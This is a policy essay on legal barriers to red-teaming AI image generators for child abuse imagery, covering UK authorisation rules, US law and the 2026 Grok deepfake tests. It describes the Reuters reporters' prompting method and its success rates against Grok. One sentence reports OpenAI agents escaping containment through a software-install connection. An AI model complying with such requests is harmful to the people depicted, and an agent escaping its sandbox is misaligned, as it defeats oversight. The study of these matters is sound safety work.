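Under section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of the regulations before it can become law, though they normally can't amend it. The same applies if ministers later change the list of offences. The UK government chose this procedure because the regulations would create a defence to serious crimes and might create new ones. Ministers must also consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on matters within those bodies' powers.

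The regulations may let ministers attach conditions to an authorisation, and change, suspend or withdraw it. Conditions can appear in the regulations, where Parliament sees them, or ministers can set them case by case. The regulations may also require testers to pay fees to recover the cost of running the scheme.

The regulations may also create a new offence of breaking a condition, punishable only by a fine. The government has not committed to this, but argues in its memorandum that it may need such an offence if an authorised tester seriously breaches the safety conditions.

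A fine would be useful because the Act doesn't settle whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence. Suppose a charity skips a counselling session that its authorisation requires but otherwise complies. Prosecuting its staff for making CSAM would be grossly excessive, but ignoring the breach would make the condition pointless. An employee who took the images home for private use, however, should face the ordinary criminal law rather than just a fine, because keeping images for oneself isn't part of testing.

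### Who ministers could authorise

Section 111 refers to "persons", which in law includes organisations, without specifying a kind. Ministers could therefore authorise an AI company, a charity, a newspaper or a university. The memorandum confirms that they could also authorise civil servants.

Ministers intend to use the defence more narrowly than the law allows. The UK government named AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF, and AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number" of organisations. AISI plans for academics to help design the conditions, not to do the testing. A university is eligible in law but has no particular reason yet to expect an authorisation. It would have a stronger case if it already worked closely with the police or the IWF and could store the material securely.

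A university that did get an authorisation would no longer risk prosecution for the listed crimes, but its ethics committee would still have to decide whether the study was worth doing and whether junior researchers could refuse to work on it without harming their careers.

The regulations will also have to specify whom an organisation's authorisation protects. Permanent staff are the obvious group, but a developer may use contractors to label outputs and rent computers from a cloud company, which might then be storing illegal images. If the authorisation names only the developer, its suppliers could reasonably refuse to take part.

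In the meantime, university researchers have to rely on proxy tests. These tests would probably remain the better choice for many questions even with an authorisation, because a team can screen thousands of add-on files without producing an image from each one.

### Safeguards for authorised testing

AISI is working with the Home Office on the conditions for testing, and plans to consult companies, child-safety organisations, police and academics. It says the safeguards should stop sensitive material from leaking, set clear limits on what testers may do, and protect researchers' wellbeing. These are sensible aims, but the government doesn't appear to have published detailed rules, so it is too early to judge how well the safeguards would work.

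Preventing leaks depends mostly on where the test runs, and the safest place is a computer with no connection to any outside network. Even a narrow exception is dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped through a connection meant for installing software.

The limits on testing should include a maximum number of images, normally one for each version of the model. An authorisation could set that maximum and require software that stops the test automatically when it is reached. It could also forbid testers to use photographs of real children. Some risk to real children would remain, because a model can reproduce a face from its training data even if no one asks for it.

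Staff wellbeing is harder to protect because somebody usually has to look at the output. Software can sort most of it, but the institute lists reliable detection of CSAM in model outputs as an unsolved technical problem, so a person would need to confirm at least the result that decides the test. A strict limit on the number of images would also reduce how much disturbing material each person sees.

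### What the protocol with Thorn adds

In December 2025 the institute and Thorn, a child-safety organisation, published a protocol on preventing AI-made CSAM. It is mainly guidance for companies on what to do with test results and how to reduce risks that testing doesn't address, and it doesn't give anyone permission to test.

The protocol sets out principles for developers on building models that are harder to prompt or adapt for abuse. It also suggests how websites that host other people's models can monitor misuse, control access and respond when they find a harmful model. Thorn (2025) describes it as covering the whole life of an AI system, from training to content moderation, and as extending the organisation's earlier "Safety by Design" principles.

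The advice to hosting sites is probably the most valuable addition, because an authorised tester's finding that a model is dangerous achieves little if a popular website keeps offering the model. The protocol's weakness is that it is voluntary. AISI encourages companies to adopt it, but the sites that most need the advice may be the least likely to follow it.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

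The defence would remove an obstacle for developers who want to test, but it wouldn't require anyone to test. A company that would rather not know what its model can produce could choose not to apply for authorisation. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the reform but argued that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

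In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed something close to this. Her amendment, in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers, would have required online services, including chatbots, to assess the risk that someone would use them to create abuse images of children. A company regulated under the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on illegal content online, would have had two working days to report any risk to Ofcom, and would also have had to agree on steps to reduce it. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a supporter argued that voluntary promises and enforcement after the event come too late, when a child has already become a victim.

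Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* without the amendment, but the Act gives ministers a broader power to extend duties in the Online Safety Act to AI services. These could include a duty to assess the risk of illegal content, so some form of compulsory assessment may still be introduced. Ministers must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have already produced draft regulations.

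Ministers have been reluctant to make AI testing compulsory more generally. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of the most advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his warning that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it regulated alone. Reynolds wasn't discussing CSAM, where the argument is weaker. A large developer seems unlikely to give up its British customers to avoid checking whether its product makes abuse images of children.

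More seriously, compulsory direct testing would lead many more companies to make CSAM, when the government wants only a few organisations to handle it. Kidron's amendment largely avoided this because it required a risk assessment without specifying the kind of test. A developer could start with proxy tests and ask an authorised body to test directly only if the results left real doubt. That seems better than leaving the decision to developers or obliging each of them to produce illegal images. This approach depends on the defence, so ministers would need to finish the regulations before imposing the duty.

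### How much the scheme leaves to ministers

The Act sets no criteria for choosing testers. It doesn't require ministers to publish the names of authorised testers, and it gives rejected applicants no right of appeal. The regulations could add all three, but they don't have to. Parliament has no vote on individual authorisations. The government considers authorisation "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

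The government defends this flexibility by arguing that conditions are likely to be technical, that AI changes quickly, and that ministers may need to authorise a new tester promptly to avoid a gap in testing. In the 2025 debate, Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat, asked how easily the Bill's measures could keep up with the technology. Detailed rules in an Act would have made keeping up harder.

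This is a good reason to keep rules about data storage out of an Act of Parliament, but a less convincing one for leaving out the criteria for choosing testers, since the qualities of a trustworthy tester don't change with every new model. A government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain may also prefer to authorise the companies themselves, or charities that work well with them, over an outspoken critic. Fees could discourage small charities and university departments from applying. A rejected applicant could ask a court to review the decision, but the court would consider only whether the decision was lawful, not whether another choice would have been better.

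Many of these problems would be easy to fix. The regulations could require ministers to publish the criteria, the names of authorised testers and the reasons for any refusal. If naming a tester created a security risk, ministers could give the name to a parliamentary committee in private.

Even with its present faults, licensing suits CSAM better than a general defence would. If anyone could plead a "reasonable excuse" for making CSAM, as they can for sexual deepfakes of adults, offenders would have an incentive to call themselves researchers. Under a licensing scheme, the police can check whether a person is authorised, and ministers can limit the number of images in advance.

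However, a licence protects only people who expected to need one. A reporter who sends an innocent request to a chatbot and receives an abuse image may have found a worse flaw than any authorised tester has, but the scheme does not help the reporter keep or pass on the evidence. The government could reduce this problem by giving clear instructions on how to report such an image immediately without copying it. Requiring a minister's permission to generate offensive text that depicts nobody would be hard to justify, because it would stop much useful research and prevent very little harm.

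### Models that people alter after the test

AISI accepts that checks before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Even if a developer tests its model thoroughly and finds no problem, someone else can remove the safeguards and train it on abuse images. The original test result is then a poor guide to what the altered version will do.

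Authorised testers can partly answer this by retraining a copy of the model on an isolated computer and recording how much data and effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. The Act's definition of testing seems broad enough to include such retraining, and the image-generator offence is among those the defence can cover. Training the copy on real abuse images would use the victims' suffering again, so a harmless substitute, like the child wearing glasses in Cretu and colleagues' experiments, would be better where it can answer the question.

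The other response is to act against altered models directly. The image-generator offence will apply to people who make or share these models, and the protocol encourages hosting sites to find and remove them. The power to extend the Online Safety Act may help less, because it defines an AI service as an internet service. That definition would cover a website that offers a generator to visitors, but not a model running on somebody's laptop.

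None of these measures can retrieve copies that offenders already have. A developer that has released an open-weight model can't repair a flaw for every user at once, as a company can when the model runs on its own computers. Testing before release is therefore more important for open-weight models, even though it less reliably predicts what people will later do with them.

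## Testing for child abuse imagery in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the British licensing scheme. Federal law bans most AI-made CSAM and has no exemption for research. Tech Policy Press reports that companies and outside researchers have no federal protection when testing whether a model can make it. The only group the federal government authorises to handle CSAM is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that collects reports of it for the police.

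NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026). The reports include failed attempts and uploaded files, so they don't show how many new images people made. Some of the increase may also come from companies searching more thoroughly.

### What federal law forbids

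Federal statutes still call CSAM "child pornography". Section 2256 of the federal criminal code defines it as a picture or video of sexually explicit conduct that meets at least one of these conditions:

- Its production involved a real person under 18.
- It is a computer-generated image that is, or is indistinguishable from, an image of a real minor.
- Someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to take part.

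Stamos, in *Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, quotes the definition of sexually explicit conduct, which covers simulated acts as well as real ones.

Section 2252A makes it a crime to knowingly receive, distribute or possess child abuse imagery, or to attempt to do so. Receiving it carries a minimum sentence of five years. A tester who asks an online generator for an abuse image and gets one has arguably received and possessed it. A request that the generator blocks may still count as an attempt.

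The ban is harder to defend under the Constitution when the child doesn't exist. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on images that merely appeared to show minors. The government may ban ordinary CSAM because its production harms a child, and the court held that this reason doesn't apply to wholly invented children. In response, Congress narrowed the definition to "indistinguishable" images in 2003. It also added section 1466A, which bans obscene images of minors, including drawings, whether or not the child exists.

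An image is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A researcher could argue that a test output has scientific value, but a jury might well judge the picture rather than the reason for making it. Few researchers would risk prison by relying on this defense.

In *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who studies this area of law. She said that appeals courts have generally found no constitutional protection for sexual images that depict an identifiable child. She had also seen the Justice Department use the obscenity statute in at least half a dozen AI cases involving images of invented children.

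### Defences that almost fit a tester

Section 2252A has a defence for people who possessed fewer than three images. They must have promptly and in good faith either taken reasonable steps to destroy each image or reported it to the police and given them access to it, without keeping a copy or letting anyone but the police see it. Section 1466A has a matching defence.

This defence is much more useful to somebody who comes across an image by accident than to a testing team, even one that stops at the first confirmed output. It applies only to a charge of possession, and a prosecutor could instead charge the team with receiving or attempting to receive the image, or with producing it under section 1466A. The team also couldn't show the image to the developer who has to fix the flaw.

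Another defence applies if the maker used no real minor to produce the image, but it isn't available when the image shows an identifiable child. Even if the child is invented, the defendant has to prove that no real minor was used, and a prosecutor could reply that the model was trained on photographs of real children. It is unclear whether training on those photographs counts as using the children in them.

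Online companies also have to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC. The industry group Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) confirms that this includes illegal material found during red teaming, so a developer may have to report evidence against its own staff. The group has created a standard reporting template that identifies an image as a test output and explains that there is no typical suspect or victim. The template should save investigators from searching for a child who doesn't exist, but it doesn't protect the staff from prosecution.

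### The ruling in United States v. Anderegg

The latest important ruling concerns an alleged offender rather than a tester. Prosecutors say Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children, and sent some to a minor. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a child under 16. The government accepted that the images in the charges didn't depict a real child.

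On 25 August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. Lee (2026) explained in *United States v. Anderegg* that two Supreme Court decisions controlled the case. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the possession of obscene material at home, and *Free Speech Coalition* rejected similar arguments for banning images of invented children. The Supreme Court allowed a ban on possessing CSAM at home in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), but that case involved real children.

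The government argued that offenders could use AI images to groom children, that the images might normalise abuse, and that a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM. It also argued that realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a real child appears in a picture. The full opinion, *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (Law.co, 2026), rejects all four arguments because the Supreme Court rejected them in 2002. The judges expressed "some misgivings" about applying that decision to modern image generators, but they had no power to overrule it.

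The ruling gives testers very little protection. It protects possession at home, which wouldn't help a team in a company office or a university laboratory. The charges of producing and distributing the images remain, so even a researcher working at home could face prosecution for making an image. The ruling also binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

A tester who uses an online generator receives the image from the company's computers, and another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, has taken a stricter view of receiving obscene images. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a man convicted over obscene anime images argued that the Constitution protected him because they showed no real children. The court disagreed because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images of real or fictional children. In March 2026, his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case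 (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

Two of the three judges in Anderegg said they would benefit from the Supreme Court's guidance. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the court to clarify the law. But a ruling would most likely settle which images the government may ban for everyone. Testers need permission to make images that remain illegal for other people, and Congress is better placed to give it.

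### What the 2025 Stanford study found

Shelby Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Liu examined how different groups were responding to AI-made CSAM. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* summarises their finding that legal risk was hindering red teaming at mainstream AI model developers.

*Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) draws on interviews with 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025: nine employees of non-governmental organisations, eight staff at online platforms, eight people from groups that train schools, seven academics, six current or former police officers, four state legislators or aides, three NCMEC staff, two federal employees, two victims, a victim's parent, a victim's lawyer and a teacher.

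Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that individual employees "don't want to go to prison for doing their jobs", while companies worry about both legal liability and bad publicity. An employer can pay a fine or hire lawyers, but the employee would have to serve any prison sentence, so a manager's assurance that a test is safe may not persuade the person who has to run it.

The evidence on testing comes from a small part of the sample. Only eight interviewees worked for platforms, and only some of those platforms were AI companies. The researchers recruited mostly through existing contacts and couldn't interview any firms that sell red teaming, which would probably know which tests their clients avoid. Companies also have a reason to blame the law when they skip tests they didn't want to run. The study is good evidence that the fear exists, but it can't show how many tests the law has prevented.

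An account from Thorn, the child-safety organisation that helped write the British protocol, supports the finding. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Tech Policy Press that its staff would do more red teaming themselves if they could, but don't know which parts are legally risky. Unlike an AI company, Thorn has no obvious reason to avoid finding flaws in other companies' models.

In 2024, companies including Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site CivitAI committed to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red teaming for AI-made CSAM. Anthropic has said that in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material. But companies rarely describe these tests publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether staff request images, use proxies or test only text.

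### Testing through partners and proxies

One way to work within the ban is to let an authorised organisation handle the images. Thorn, which builds software that detects CSAM, relies on partners to store and review the material. When the software performs badly, Thorn's engineers can't look at the images it got wrong and have to wait for the partner's feedback. That delay is tolerable for a detection program that changes every few months, but it is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to adjust a filter and retest it the same afternoon.

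Developers can also use proxy tests, which are lawful substitutes for direct testing. The Tech Coalition recommends consulting child-safety and legal experts to decide which risks a team can test directly and which need a proxy. It acknowledges that limits on direct testing reduce what a team can learn. Even a lawful request may unexpectedly produce an illegal image, so the team needs a reporting procedure before it starts testing.

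Kale, Portnoff and colleagues note in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that there are no standard datasets for evaluating whether models can make CSAM. Current methods for finding out whether a model was trained on particular images involve prompting for CSAM, which would be illegal. This is one reason to develop audits that examine a model's internal activity instead, as Suriyakumar and colleagues did with add-on files.

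A simpler approach is to infer what the model can do from tests that are legal to run. Thorn suggests that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can also make sexual images of children. Developers can check for both abilities without requesting anything illegal, and should treat a positive result as a serious warning. But this method can't be used to compare safeguards, because a model with both abilities would fail whether its filters were excellent or missing.

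Removing most pictures of children from the training data is not enough to show that a model is safe. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Tech Policy Press that in her team's experiments with images of children wearing glasses, a model could still combine two concepts after the team had filtered out about 94% of the training images of one of them.

Kale and colleagues point to research suggesting that a model needs a critical number of training examples before it can combine concepts. More thorough filtering might therefore work, but nobody can yet guarantee that it will. Developers could instead remove adult nudity from the training data, but Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that there is strong demand for explicit adult content. A company that wants to sell such content needs a model that can draw nude adults, so it has to rely on other safeguards.

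### The LAION-5B study

In 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, looked for CSAM in training data rather than in a model's output. He studied LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion image links and captions that developers had used to train popular image generators. Because the collection contains links instead of pictures, Thiel could search it without accumulating illegal images.

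He started with links that an automated classifier had rated as likely unsafe. He then used PhotoDNA, which compares each image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The researchers didn't view the pictures. They reported matches to NCMEC. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that handles such material, confirmed the matches where it could.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. Street Grace's *Response to AI Being Used to Generate CSAM* includes the confirmed figure, given as "over 1000", in its evidence that generators can make new abuse images. The confirmed entries are a tiny share of the collection, but the figure is probably an undercount because fingerprints identify only images that investigators already know about, and many of the links no longer worked.

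The study shows how researchers can divide up dangerous work so that only authorised people handle the images. But the method works poorly for testing a generator's output, because a new image has no stored fingerprint to match. A team would need a classifier that recognises unfamiliar CSAM, and Kale and colleagues point out that most organisations lack the data to build an accurate one.

Real abuse images in training data could also affect the law. In a separate opinion in Anderegg, Lee cited research on a dataset containing such images and suggested that AI-made images might increase demand for the real CSAM that models can train on. If the government could prove this, its case for banning possession at home would be closer to Osborne, where the Supreme Court allowed a ban intended to destroy the market for real abuse images.

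### Arkansas's exemption for adversarial testing

By August 2026, 46 states had made AI-generated or computer-edited child sexual abuse material a crime, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council. Arkansas's Act 977 of 2025 extended its ban to AI images but added an exemption for adversarial testing. The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025), which became the Act, defines this as "red teaming or another activity or exercise" that takes place "in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an artificial intelligence developer". The testing must aim to find harmful behaviour, work out how it happens, stress-test safeguards or carry out other structured evaluations. It must also be done in good faith and not for personal or exploitative purposes.

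The collaboration requirement leaves out academics and journalists who test a product without the company's help. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can deny a researcher protection by refusing to work with them.

The exemption is also limited to an "interactive computer service", a term in federal law that roughly means a business that gives many users access to a computer server. A company that runs a chatbot probably qualifies. A university or charity might not, even if it collaborates with a developer, and a developer that only publishes models for others to download might not either. The text doesn't specify whether a company's employees and contractors share its protection.

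Even a company that clearly qualifies could face federal charges, because a state can't create a defence to a federal crime. Federal CSAM law generally requires a link to interstate commerce, and sending a request over the internet will usually provide one. A test that involves staff or computers in another state could also break that state's law.

### OpenAI's blueprint and the proposals in Congress

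OpenAI's policy blueprint *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026) recommends that states create a safe harbour for good-faith work to detect and report CSAM, preserve evidence, and conduct safety research and red teaming. OpenAI also asks federal policymakers for clear protections, involving the Justice Department, for "good-faith image-based red teaming".

The same document recommends that states clarify that intentionally prompting for CSAM is a criminal attempt, even if the model refuses. Offenders shouldn't escape punishment because a filter worked, but testers intentionally send the same prompts. A state that adopted this recommendation without the safe harbour would increase testers' legal risk.

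OpenAI says its safe harbour "should not shield negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". Making an abuse image is itself unlawful, so on a literal reading this exception would cancel the protection. To avoid this, a bill would need to list the acts it permits, such as requesting, generating, briefly storing and reporting an image. The blueprint is also written mainly for "providers", so it's unclear whether the safe harbour would cover an independent researcher.

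Much of Congress's recent attention has gone to how platforms report abuse imagery. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) describes a bill under which platforms could face civil penalties of $50,000 to $250,000 for knowingly omitting reasonably available information about whether a reported image is AI-made. That would help investigators but concerns images that already exist. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *There’s One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, instead urged Congress to protect testing. Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026) quotes her call for immediate hearings and a legal safe harbour. In July the Tech Coalition was still asking policymakers to "help create legal environments" for clearly defined testing.

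### Comparing the remedies

Pfefferkorn has discussed several ways to protect testers, and considers a tightly drafted federal statute the most effective.

| Remedy | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Make defined tests lawful under federal law | Congress has to pass it |
| Justice Department letter | Tell testers that federal prosecutors won't charge them | The department can withdraw it |
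| Executive order | Direct federal agencies to protect testing | A president can revoke it |
| Private agreement with the department | Protect one company on negotiated terms | Each company needs its own |
| State exemption | Protect testers from that state's charges | It doesn't affect federal law or other states |

A letter would probably be the quickest option, and the department's 2022 policy on security research offers a precedent. But a company might hesitate to let staff make illegal images based on a promise that the next administration could withdraw. President Trump, for example, revoked President Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office.

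State prosecutors complicate every federal remedy. A letter from the Justice Department wouldn't bind them, and even a federal statute might not unless Congress made clear that it overrides state law. Because 46 states ban these images, a federal safe harbour that didn't address state law would leave testers exposed to many of the same charges.

Congress has been willing to pass short, practical laws on CSAM. Pfefferkorn cites the REPORT Act of 2024, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and extended to one year the time that companies must keep material they report to NCMEC. The Safe Cloud Storage Act is a closer model for testing because it concerns immunity. It protects technology companies that store CSAM for law enforcement, but only for that work.

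A testing statute could work the same way. It could protect named organisations while they test a model, provided they limit the number of images, store them securely, report them to NCMEC and delete them by a fixed date. An employee who kept a copy would lose the protection.

### Objections to a safe harbour

An offender might pose as a safety researcher to escape prosecution. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors. Police could easily check whether someone worked for the company, and a man found with abuse images on his home computer couldn't gain protection by calling himself a red teamer. An offender could still take a job as a tester, so the company would also need to record every request and stop staff from taking images home.

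But this limit would exclude the same independent researchers as the Arkansas exemption. Congress could let universities and charities qualify if a public body approved them first. Approval would take longer than signing an employment contract, but a developer couldn't use it to choose its own critics. Making independent testers wait for approval seems reasonable for CSAM, because the number of people making these images should stay small.

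Some people in Congress see a safe harbour as a favour to large technology companies and, according to Pfefferkorn, believe that "Big Tech ought to be punished, not helped". She replies that tens of millions of people use these companies' models every day, so making the models safer benefits the public. She also notes that this hostility conflicts with the push in Washington to free AI companies from regulation, though generating CSAM is, in her words, "not a good business case for innovation".

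Her reply is convincing but incomplete, because a safe harbour only permits testing. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law needs to change, but doubts that xAI wants to make its Grok chatbot much safer. A company with little interest in safety could ignore the new protection, or use it to run tests that it advertised but never acted on. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring companies that use the safe harbour to tell a regulator what they tested, what they found and what they fixed.

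The Tech Coalition warns that a high number of harmful outputs in such reports may reflect more thorough testing, and that 500 failures in 1,000 attempts is very different from 500 in 10 million. If regulators simply punished the company that reported the most failures, developers would have a reason to test less.

A more basic objection is that the test itself does harm. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that CSAM causes harm as soon as someone creates it, whereas other synthetic content does so only when someone shares it. The harm is clearest when an image shows a real child, so a statute should forbid testers to use any child's photograph or name. The harm is harder to identify when the face is invented, but the model may have learned that face from a real victim. Proxy tests should therefore come first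 even if Congress makes direct tests legal.

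## Sexual deepfakes of adults: the Grok tests of 2026

Researchers can get consent for a test that produces sexual deepfakes of adults, but not for one that produces CSAM. Outsiders therefore had more freedom to test Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after it began producing sexualised pictures of real people in the winter of 2025–26. Some asked Grok for new pictures, while others studied pictures it had already published.

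### How the pictures spread on X

Grok has a public account on X, Elon Musk's social network. Users could ask it to alter a photograph of someone, and it would post the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The account posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. Many users asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children.

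On 8 January X limited the Grok account's image-making to paying users. About a week later it announced that the account could no longer be used to put real people in revealing clothing. The account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. These limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit deepfakes were still available on Grok.

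### The Reuters test

Nine Reuters journalists, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested the Grok chatbot after X announced its restrictions. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* reports that they uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They pretended the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed. Sometimes they added that the person was shy or had suffered abuse.

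| Dates in January 2026 | Prompts | Prompts that produced sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Both batches came after X's announcement, so the test can't show how much effect the restrictions had. xAI didn't answer questions about changes between the batches, and Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower second figure reflected a real improvement or chance. If the prompts were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, but they were not fully independent, because at least one reporter followed a success with more extreme requests about the same colleague. The drop is therefore weak evidence that Grok had improved.

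In 31 of the first 45 requests that Grok fulfilled, the reporter had warned it that the person was vulnerable. Reuters doesn't say how many of the ten failed requests included a warning. Even if all ten did, Grok complied with 31 of 41 warned requests, or 76%. The warnings didn't reliably stop Grok, but these figures can't show whether they made any difference.

The reporters also tried the same or nearly the same prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all declined. This is probably the most useful result, because it shows that other developers had already prevented their models from doing what Grok did.

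Reuters did not request full nudity or explicit sex, which might have brought the images under US laws on intimate deepfakes, and Grok didn't produce any. That choice spared the reporters some humiliation, but the test provides little evidence about Grok's safeguards against nudity, because a filter could block nude pictures and still allow bikinis.

The published account doesn't explain how the reporters recorded one another's consent, who saw the pictures or whether anyone deleted them. News organisations rarely publish such details, but an ethics committee would want them for a test that produced at least 74 sexualised images of nine colleagues.

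### Studies of pictures already on X

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, studied images Grok had already posted instead of prompting it for new ones. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days, starting on 29 December. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

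The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results of the AI-assisted count. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%, which scales up to about three million. It also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

If the sample was random, the 95% margin of error on the 65% figure is about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images. The estimate for children is based on far fewer cases, so its range is proportionally wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for mistakes by the software that sorted the images.

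The definition matters more than the sampling error. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that CCDH didn't say how many of the images were made without consent. The definition would have covered Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. Others have since overstated the figure for children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), for example, refers to "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. The number is an estimate, not a minimum, and a picture of a child in swimwear isn't necessarily CSAM under the law.

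Two other studies, using different dates and definitions, found lower percentages. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts showed sexualised women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2025) examined 20,000 images posted between 25 December and 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. About 81% of those people appeared to be women. The exact share is uncertain, but it was large by all of these measures.

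Sampling doesn't create new deepfakes, but researchers can't control what they collect. A team that downloads 20,000 images from a source like this may find that some are illegal to possess, even for research.

Researchers also need access to the platform's data. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems, into sexualized images.

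### A study of nudify sites that uploaded no photographs

"Nudify" services are sites and apps that use AI to remove the clothes from people in photographs. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 such websites in 2024, without using them to make images, for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025). They went through each site as a new customer would, recording its advertisements, prices, sign-up process and rules on deleting data. Two researchers assessed the first ten sites separately and agreed closely.

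Nineteen of the sites specialised in undressing women. Ten stated that users needed the consent of the person in the photograph, three of them only in their terms of service. Nine offered to show the person in a sexual act.

In their ethics statement and introduction, Gibson and colleagues explain that they refused to give potentially hostile site operators a photograph of any real person. They ruled out celebrities, stock photographs and pictures of themselves. They also left the sites unnamed to avoid sending them customers, made sure other people on campus didn't see the screens, and hired a therapist for the team.

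The team did keep screenshots, some of which contain explicit pictures of people who may never have agreed to appear. Other researchers can apply for access, but the team checks their identity and purpose and may forbid them to share the material.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British research charity, was stricter and kept none of the intimate images it came across in its research for *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), which covers 181 sites with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Keeping the images could have created legal risks, distressed staff and harmed the people depicted again. Keeping none protects those people better than a restricted archive does, but it makes the work harder for others to check.

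Researchers can study a business that openly sells digital undressing by looking at its advertisements. That method would have revealed little about Grok in late January, when X was publicly promising to prevent pictures that Reuters could still obtain.

### What each method can show

| Method | Best evidence of | Main gap | People exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters: ask for new pictures | What the product will do now | How often the public makes such requests | The reporters shown, and anyone who views the results |
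| CCDH: sample published pictures | The scale of public misuse | Private use, and whether people consented | People already depicted, and the researchers |
| Gibson and colleagues: examine the services | What the services offer and how they make money | Whether they work as advertised | People in the sites' sample images, and the researchers |

Sampling public posts and testing a chatbot directly can give opposite impressions of the same company. After X restricted Grok's public account, a new sample of its posts would probably have shown a large improvement, but the reporters found that the chatbot still complied with most of their requests in private.

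Researchers should generally start with published material and make new pictures only to answer questions that material can't. Sampling had already established that Grok produced sexualised images on a huge scale, so repeating that finding with volunteers would have exposed them for no benefit. Reuters had a better reason for its test because outsiders couldn't see the chatbot's private output.

### US law on making and publishing

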